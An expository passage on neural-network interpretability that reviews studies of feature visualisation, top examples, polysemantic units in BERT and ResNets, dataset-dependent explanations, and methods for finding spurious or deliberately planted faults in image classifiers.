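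Optimised images look unlike anything in ImageNet, but an ordinary change of data set doesn't explain why they fail the test. The researchers repeated the comparisons between photographs with two other data sets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, on which standard networks are about 10–15% less accurate. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still more similar to each other inside the network than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, in all but the last few layers. Optimised images may, however, simply be much stranger than either set.

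Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The conclusion is broader than the test, which covered one network, one way of making the images and only the units for classes, not those in the middle of the network. The test also compares each channel at each position separately, so an ear in the top left corner does not match an ear in the top right. This affects comparisons between photographs too, but it may penalise optimised images more, because they often repeat a pattern across the frame.

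An image that passes the test could still mislead the viewer. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a data set where all the cows stand on grass. An optimised image of a cow on grass could pass, but a viewer might think the unit responds to cows.

Top examples pass the test because they are photographs, which the network processes like any others. But the theorem extends to them too, since two functions can have the same ten top examples and differ greatly on images that score slightly lower. Showing real photographs therefore avoids unnatural images but still covers only a narrow part of the range of scores.

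### One unit in several data sets

Language models are a useful example because their top examples are sentences, whose differences are easy to describe. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences from each collection that activated a given unit most.

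For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in 1940 and the announcement of a record contract. Those from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or a piece of clothing. Each set looks coherent, so a researcher with text from only one of these sources would have little reason to doubt the unit's apparent meaning.

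Many other units behaved the same way. Two people looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top examples, compared with 14% of the random groups. The patterns differed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

Random directions in the activation space did as well as units, and both people found a pattern in 82% of those groups. A consistent theme among top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has any special role in the model.

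Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region for each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences at the edge of a region tend to share a theme whichever direction the researcher chose. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, as the 14% for random groups shows.

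Some of the meanings are real but hold only within one kind of text. The researchers tracked how often particular words occurred as a unit's activation increased. The frequency rose or fell steadily for 27.0% of word-unit pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both.

The choice of data set also affects which part of a unit's activation range a researcher sees. For any two data sets, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped only 38% of the time, so a sentence that ranks at the top in one might be unremarkable in another.

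The four text collections used to study BERT differ from one another more than two samples of ImageNet would, so the effect may be weaker in many studies of images. But similar cases occur in image models. For example, the DINOv2 feature that responded to pictures of Brazil had lamps as its top examples in ImageNet.

### What appears below the top

Even within one data set, a polysemantic unit can mislead a viewer if it responds slightly more strongly to one thing than to another. For example, a unit's activation might be between 9 and 12 for 50 photographs of cats, and between 6 and 9 for 500 photographs of cars. All nine top examples would show cats, although ten out of every eleven strong activations come from cars. The unit would appear to have one clear meaning, so the viewer would have no reason to look for another.

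A second kind of image can also stay hidden because it is rare. Suppose cats and cars activate the unit equally strongly, but only a tenth of the strong activations come from cars. Nine examples chosen at random from these will include no cars 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and 30 examples will include none 4% of the time. A viewer who does see both may be tempted to look for something they share, such as sleekness, which was once suspected of being the common feature of cats and cars.

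Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied a real unit like the one in the first example, number 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50. They divided its activations into eight equal intervals from zero to the maximum and counted the classes in each. Snow and skiing appeared at the top, while dogs and similar animals predominated lower down. Three earlier methods for describing units automatically, which focus on high activations, all missed the dogs. The two themes may be connected, since ImageNet has a class for dog sleds, but a viewer who saw only skiers would not expect the unit to respond to a dog indoors.

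A unit doesn't always respond to a different concept in its lower range. Unit 140 in the same layer responds to birds throughout its range, although the kinds of bird change from one interval to the next.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) studied the last layer of a ResNet18 using photographs in which people had outlined and labelled objects, colours and scenes. The program sorts a unit's activations at each position in the image into five ranges. For each range, it searches for the combination of three labels, joined by terms such as "and not", that best matches the areas where the activation falls in that range. It scores a match by dividing the area that the labels and those activations share by the total area that either covers.

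Unit 368 matched windmills in one range of activation, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. Unit 455 matched streets in several ranges, in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the figure at 31%, considering only the highest activations.

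These percentages are rough. La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgement is subjective, and a unit with labels for five ranges has more chances to show something unrelated than a unit with labels for only one. The labels also fit the activations loosely, as the table shows. "Unspecialised" means the program produced only generic labels, such as "black or blue or grey", like those it produces for an untrained network.

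| Activation range | Unspecialised | Average match |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 0.27 |
| Second | 37% | 0.15 |
| Third | 1% | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0% | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0% | 0.09 |

The labels match the activations best in the lowest range, but only because colours cover much of any photograph. In the highest range, the two share less than a tenth of their combined area. So an unrelated label in one range could be a poor description rather than a sign of a second meaning.

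La Rosa and colleagues found that the highest activations often fall on an object and the lower ones on its surroundings, such as the sky or a building. A unit that responds strongly to windmills might respond weakly to the sky beside them without being a sky detector.

The figures show that a display of top examples loses the most in the middle ranges, where the program found specific labels almost as consistently as at the top. The lowest range contains little that a picture could explain.

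### When lower images must differ

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, had already looked further down the ranking of images for units in two networks. They chose the units that seemed easiest to interpret and took random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The names their program had given the units mostly suited the images from the top 0.1%, but those from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the name. Names for colours suited these wider samples better than names for objects did.

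Part of this decline is unavoidable. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class. Even if a unit detected a single class perfectly, that class's photographs would fill only the top 0.1%. The top 1% contains 500 photographs, so at least 450 would show something else. Colours are much more common, which may be why their names held up. Oikarinen and Weng likewise note that their own data had few images for each high-level concept.

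Percentages alone therefore can't show whether a unit has a second meaning, because the strength of the lower activations also matters. If a unit's activation is 10 for its own class and close to zero for everything else, the other 450 images give no information about what it detects. But if those images have activations around 7 and all show dogs, the unit may also detect dogs.

SAE features should suffer less from this problem, because sparse autoencoders are meant to separate meanings that units mix. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) checked one feature of a small language model across its whole range. Its top examples suggested that it responds when a word that earlier came before "board" appears again. In a text that mentions a blackboard, for example, the feature becomes active at a later "black", and the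 model predicts "board".

The researchers wrote a simple program to find this pattern and compared its results with the feature's activations. The two agreed closely except at the weakest activations, where the feature was sometimes active without the pattern. The researchers attribute this to mundane causes. In a million words and word fragments, they also found 68 places where the program detected the pattern but the feature was inactive. They checked these by hand and judged that "board" would have been a poor prediction in all of them, often because the text gave a stronger reason to expect another word.

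An interpretation based on the top of this feature's activation range held for most of that range. The researchers picked the feature as a case study, and its pattern is precise enough for a program to recognise. A feature for a concept such as "striped" would be harder to check, because someone would have to decide which of thousands of photographs count as striped.

### Do high activations matter most?

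A defender of top examples could reply that weak activations hardly matter, because a unit influences the next layer through its activation multiplied by a weight. If the weight is 0.5, an activation of 10 contributes 5 and an activation of 1 contributes only 0.5. On this view, top examples show the cases in which the unit affects the next layer most.

However, there are many more images with ordinary activations. If ten images have an activation of 10 and a thousand have an activation of 1, the ten contribute 50 in total and the thousand contribute 500. In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng tested which group matters more. They set the activation of each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and error on every image in ImageNet's validation set. They counted the size of each change, regardless of whether the unit had helped or harmed the prediction.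 The table shows how much of a unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last block | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A top example counts for more than an average image. The top hundred images, 0.2% of the total, account for 1.5% of a typical unit's effect, more than seven times their share. The difference is largest in late layers, where researchers most often use prototypes to look for objects, and it nearly disappears in the first layer. But even a perfect understanding of those hundred images would leave more than 98% of a typical unit's effect unexplained.

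The method may even favour high activations, since setting a unit to zero is a bigger change when the unit is very active. The right measure also depends on the viewer's purpose. Unit 136's top examples are a good place to check whether a network has learned to recognise skiers at all, but they could mislead a viewer who wants to know why the network misclassified a particular dog.

### Showing more of the range

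The simplest remedy is to add examples that activate the concept less strongly. For SAE features, Kissane and colleagues show examples from randomly chosen parts of the activation range next to the top examples. A data set already contains the necessary images, so this requires little more than a longer display.

How the researcher divides the range of activations affects what the viewer sees. With equal shares of images, most of the display shows weak activations, because most images barely activate a typical unit. With equal intervals of activation, such as the eight Oikarinen and Weng used for unit 136, strong activations get more space, but the highest intervals may contain only a few images. The researcher can also choose images in proportion to the unit's effect on the output. Going by the averages in the last table, a display of ten pictures would then have about three from the top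 tenth of images, five from the rest of the top half and two from the bottom half, whereas a conventional display takes all ten from the top 0.02%.

A second remedy is to give each unit several prototypes, one for each range of activation, so that unit 136 would have a skier and a dog. Clustering the images, as Multifaceted Feature Visualization does, would also separate cats from cars when both activate a unit equally strongly, which dividing by range would not. But more prototypes can make a unit harder to understand. The program La Rosa and colleagues used produces up to fifteen labels per unit, and many labels for the lowest range are generic.

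Sampling more of the range doesn't help if the data set is too narrow. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several data sets. A researcher who thinks that a unit responds to songs could test this on Wikipedia, which also contains sentences about songs. If sentences about battles activate the unit more than those about songs, the interpretation is at best incomplete.

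No one has yet directly tested with people whether showing more of the range helps. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme test photographs, they kept the examples at the extremes, so their results do not show whether examples from the middle would have made the task easier.

The closest evidence comes from written descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2 × "dog" + 1 × "pet", and choose the concepts and weights to fit the whole range of activations. To test these descriptions, they had an image-and-text model estimate how likely each concept was to appear in new photographs, then used the weighted sum to predict the unit's activation. For units near the end of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best of the three older methods, which concentrate on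 high activations. Part of the gain probably came from allowing up to ten concepts per unit instead of a single description.

Even the better descriptions left most of each unit's behaviour unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with those predicted from its description and measured how well the network kept its original behaviour. The average score was 0.07, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and giving every photograph the unit's average activation scores 0.

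## Can looking at prototypes uncover a wrong concept?

A prototype can reveal a mistake even if it doesn't explain everything a unit does. A well-known example comes from the 2015 blog post that introduced DeepDream. Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for the class "dumbbell", and the four they published showed dumbbells with arms attached. They concluded that the network had failed to separate dumbbells from the people who lift them, and suggested that its training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

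The pictures are good evidence that arms raise the network's output for "dumbbell", at least when the image also contains dumbbells. The regulariser probably did not add the arms, because matching simple statistics of photographs favours smooth shapes but not arms in particular.

However, the pictures don't show how much the arms matter. Optimisation adds anything that raises the score, so an arm could appear whether it supplied half of the score or a twentieth. The network might still easily recognise a dumbbell on a shop shelf, with no arm in view. The guess about the training images would be simple to check by looking at them, but the blog post reports neither this check nor a test on dumbbells without arms. It also describes only one striking case, so we can't tell how often odd details in optimised images matter.

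### Where a strange detail can come from

An unexpected detail in a prototype doesn't always come from the network.

| Possible source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Images that defined the concept | Photographs of hedges often include paths, so the vector for "hedge" also responds to paving | Train the vector on other photographs |
| Data set searched | Most of the striped things in the collection stand on grass | Search another collection |
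| Image prior | The diffusion model tends to draw flowers around bees | Use a different prior |
| Network | Arms raise the output for "dumbbell" | Add or remove arms in photographs |

An optimised image for a class is made without example images or a search through a data set, so the arms must have come from the network or the image prior. A concept vector, however, depends on its examples. The "CEO" vector ranked pinstripes first, perhaps because of the suits in its example pictures. The choice of layer can also matter, since vectors for the same concept can differ between layers.

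An explanation can depend heavily on the data set used to produce it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They explained it using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal, looking for the labelled objects whose presence best predicted the network's output for each scene. With ADE20K, the main objects for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road.

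For "cornfield", the Pascal explanation included dogs and the ADE20K explanation of the same network did not. The difference may come from the collections, since dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and only 0.5% of those in ADE20K. Someone who used only Pascal would not see this difference and might suspect that the network recognises cornfields partly by dogs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also labelled 123 units with the concept that best matched each unit's strongest activations. Sixty of the units got very different labels from the two collections. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal. Some of these units could be polysemantic, but the researchers found that a unit's match with its label from the other collection was usually too weak to count.

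Concept vectors differed as well. For 32 concepts, the average cosine between the vector from ADE20K and the vector from Pascal was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. The classifiers that produced the vectors still recognised their concepts well within their own collections. Images optimised for the two "rock" vectors could therefore look quite different, even though both vectors could be used to pick out photographs of rocks.

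Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a collection of images similar to the network's training data. This makes sense for explaining how a network handles familiar images, but it could hide a fault that only unfamiliar images would trigger. Someone looking for faults may therefore also need a collection of images unlike the training data.

### What crowdworkers found

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) carried out the most extensive search for wrong concepts through prototypes. They looked for spurious features, things that often appear with an object but aren't part of it, such as the fingers in photographs of plasters.

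They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist carefully designed noise, because the units of such networks tend to match things people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class output. They calculated a unit's contribution by multiplying its average activation for images the network assigned to the class by its weight in the class output.

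For each of the 1,160 combinations of class and unit, five crowdworkers saw the five images from the class that activated the unit most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images optimised to activate the unit more strongly. They judged whether the unit responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. In 160 cases (about 14%), spread across 93 of the 232 classes, the majority chose a separate object or the background, which made the unit spurious for that class. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

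The optimised images sometimes clarified ambiguous heatmaps. In a photograph of a cougar behind wires, the heatmap covered both the animal and the wires, but the optimised version strengthened the wires. Because the workers saw all three kinds of picture together, the study doesn't show how many spurious features they would have found from top examples alone.

Five images are few to judge from, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgement held further down the ranking. For each spurious unit, they took the 65 training images of the class with the highest activations, which is only 5% of a typical ImageNet class, and showed other workers the top five and bottom five of these. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

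To test whether other networks depend on the same things these units respond to, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. Without noise, it classified 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on spurious regions, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6 points. The noise was weak enough that a person could still recognise everything in the picture.

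The drake is one of the clearest cases. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one region of the object. The comparison is lenient because it can set the most damaging spurious region against the least damaging part of the object. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

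The study is strong evidence that people can use prototypes to find spurious features that matter. But Singla and Feizi had already selected the important units and asked the workers directly whether each one responded to the object, which is help an ordinary inspector might not have. They also chose the classes partly because networks classified them especially well or badly, so the 14% may not apply to ImageNet as a whole. And they note that heatmaps and optimised images may not reveal features that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

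### Faults planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a network's natural faults, which is a disadvantage for research. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted twelve faults in a ResNet-50, four of each of three types. They retrained the network on ImageNet with a few altered or mislabelled images, so that each trigger led to a particular wrong class.

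| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A clownfish makes the network predict "albatross" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it predict "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object in the scene | A fork makes it predict "cicada" | 31–43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the faults. Top examples would not have revealed them either, unless the data set contained the triggers. Optimised images should have an advantage here.

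Casper and colleagues compared nine methods of making or choosing revealing images. For each fault, participants saw ten images from one method and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. With the best individual method, participants picked the right trigger 49% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, they recognised it in about 42% of cases.

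Images optimised with Fourier parameters, the approach used in *Feature Visualization*, gave some of the worst results. When a small network instead computed each pixel's colour from its position, the optimised images for the same class outputs were among the best. Both approaches maximised the same score, so whether the fault became visible depended on how the image was parameterised.

Images for units inside the network helped less than those for the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger activates a pattern of many units, each of which also responds to things unrelated to the fault. The other successful methods searched for a patch that changed the network's prediction when pasted into a photograph. This approach may work better because an image optimised for "albatross" can simply show an albatross, whereas a patch that is not allowed to resemble one has to change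 the prediction some other way.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to improve on these results. One team, Yun and colleagues, beat the 49% with patches from a modified image generator. Tagade and Rumbelow optimised whole images and found that maximising the class output tended to hide the planted triggers behind the natural features of the class. Maximising a cosine instead reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

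The contest also included four secret faults. Entrants knew which wrong class each fault led to, but had to name the trigger without a list to choose from. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All five entries identified the spoon. Two found all four triggers, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

Some wrong guesses resembled the class more than they resembled the trigger. For the fault that led to "punching bag", one entrant guessed boxing gloves when the trigger was a potted plant. For "drum", the same entrant guessed a barrel when the trigger was a carrot. Boxing gloves may well raise the output for "punching bag" in any ImageNet network, so an inspector can find something that affects a class and still miss the fault.

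The two entries that found every planted fault compared the faulty network with a sound one. One of them, Nicolson's TextCAVs, used no pictures. It turned words into concept vectors and listed those that influenced a class more in the faulty network than in an ordinary ImageNet network. This comparison works well for planted faults, but two networks trained on the same photographs may share any fault that comes from those photographs.

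Casper and colleagues caution that natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because training tends to create a very strong link between a planted trigger and its class. Even with that link, no method in the original study or the competition reliably helped people recognise the style triggers. Styles affect the whole image and have no outline to point to.

### Faults that nobody suspects

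In these tests, people knew that the network had a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the fault is unknown. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds.

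Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, TCAV scores (which measure a concept vector's influence on a class) and lists of the training images that most affected a prediction, but not top examples or optimised images. The TCAV results still bear on prototypes, because an analyst has to choose a concept before making a picture of its vector. Testing the concept "tag" showed that the network relied on it, but when the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the flawed network from a sound one.

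Two hundred people then rated how likely they would be to recommend a network for identifying dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were told about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
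| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores clearly rejected the flawed network. Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the flawed network's rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations raised some doubt. But people who saw influential training images also gave the sound network a 3, so their doubt did not depend on whether there was a flaw.

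Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even when the researchers tested for them directly. The style triggers and the JPEG compression that misled ProtoPNet were also hard to detect. Pictures seem to work best for revealing faults that involve a recognisable object.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also studies spurious signals unknown to the user, but its subtitle gives a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective. Both studies compare explanations of flawed networks with explanations of sound ones. Someone inspecting a single network can't make this comparison and would have to recognise by eye that an explanation looks wrong.

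### A bias that top examples hide

Even someone who knows what to look for can miss a wrong concept if the examples are too extreme. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts in simple black-and-white images. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, and the network partly learned to use position to tell the shapes apart.

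The six images with the highest output for "square" all showed large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The researchers then took six random images from the middle of the range, where the output changes from positive to negative. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and the rest showed squares elsewhere. The output for "square" was therefore about the same for another shape on the left, where squares usually appeared, as for a square elsewhere.

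A possible explanation is that position matters mainly when the shape is unclear, and a large square is easy to recognise. Since very different functions can share the same maximum, top examples alone could not have ruled this out. Still, twelve images from an artificial data set are weak evidence, and the researchers already knew about the bias. Someone who did not know might see only a random mixture of shapes in the six middle images.

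O'Mahony and colleagues also propose retraining the last layer of a network on images from the middle of the range, because many of these break the spurious pattern. They report that this reduced the reliance on spurious features in two collections of photographs, one of faces and one of birds.

### Having a language model write the report

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) automates the inspector's work as well as making the pictures. Like *DiffExplainer*, it optimises a prompt for a diffusion model, but it uses only real words. The language model BERT fills in blanks in a sentence, the diffusion model draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The method then adjusts an extra input to BERT so that BERT fills the blanks with words whose pictures score higher.

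To write a report, DEXTER produces 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes a caption for each picture. Another copy of GPT-4o mini reads the captions, describes what the classifier seems to rely on and states whether the class is biased.

The words alone can reveal a wrong concept. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER to test a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a data set in which most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds near water. DEXTER found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these words names a bird, and DEXTER found them without using any training images.

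The researchers then used the words to sort the training images by background, and trained a new classifier in a way that gave more weight to the rare combinations. Accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5%. For a classifier of hair colour, where few of the blond people in the data were men, it rose from 47.7% to 91.3%. The large improvement from sorting by the words supports the interpretation of them.

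The written reports are harder to assess. Carnemolla and colleagues trained one classifier to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using mostly men for the younger group and mostly women for the older one. They trained another on balanced data. People rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them about the biases beforehand. The ratings therefore measure how well the reports described a known bias, and we can't tell from them whether a reader would have discovered it.

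The reports also mention biases that the researchers did not plant. For the younger group in the biased data, the report discusses skin tone and idealised faces before mentioning a "slight focus" on men. For the older group in the balanced data, it concludes that there is no inherent bias but warns about too many serious expressions. These observations could reflect the training photographs, the kinds of faces the diffusion model usually draws, or the instruction to look for bias.

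In a more useful check of the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent visual detail from each report to the prompt and found that the new pictures raised the class output. This is evidence that the details affect the classifier, although adding a word to a prompt can change other things in the picture too.

### Turning an impression into a test

Someone who sees arms in the optimised images of dumbbells can use real photographs to test whether the network's concept of a dumbbell includes arms. All the results in this example are invented.

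The inspector can start by writing down the suspected concept, such as "An arm holding the dumbbell raises the output for 'dumbbell'." This makes it harder to change "arm" to "skin" or "gym" later to fit the results.

**Predicting scores for new images.** A colleague who has not seen any scores collects 20 pairs of photographs. In each pair, one photograph shows a dumbbell in someone's hand and the other shows a dumbbell of about the same size on the floor. The inspector predicts that the photograph with the hand will score higher and is right for 17 pairs. Someone guessing would get 17 or more right only about 0.1% of the time.

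The class output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so apart from a constant it is the score for one direction in that layer. The inspector repeats the test with 100 random directions in the same layer. Three of them also give the higher score to the dumbbell in the hand in at least 17 pairs. This 3% is far more than 0.1%, because the two groups of photographs also differ in people, clothes, lighting and other ways, and a random direction may respond to any of these differences. The dumbbell output still stands out, but less than it first seemed to.

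**Adding or removing the suspected part.** The inspector edits the photographs to get every combination of dumbbell and arm, keeping the rest of each picture the same. Suppose the highest output for any other class is always 6, so the network predicts "dumbbell" whenever the dumbbell output is above 6. The table shows three possible results.

| Photograph | If arms help | If arms are necessary | If arms don't matter |
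|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell and arm | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Dumbbell only | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Arm only | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If arms only help, they add 3 to the output with or without a dumbbell, but the network still recognises a dumbbell without an arm. If arms are necessary, removing the arm lowers the output from 12 to 3, and the network misses the dumbbell. An optimised image would probably contain arms in both cases, but someone sorting photographs for a shop would have a serious problem only if arms were necessary.

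The editing can also affect the score, for instance by leaving a smudge where the arm was. To estimate this effect, the inspector should remove an equally large piece of background from the same photographs. If this lowers the score from 12 to 11, and removing the arm instead lowers it to 9, only about 2 of the 3 points are due to the arm. Replacing the arm with a metal rack would help show whether the network responds to arms in particular or to anything that holds up a dumbbell.

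If removing the arm has no more effect than removing background, the arms in the optimised images need another explanation. The image prior might have favoured them, or arms might raise the output only in the extreme images that optimisation produces. Repeating the optimisation with a different prior, or adding and removing arms in the optimised images, would help to distinguish these explanations.
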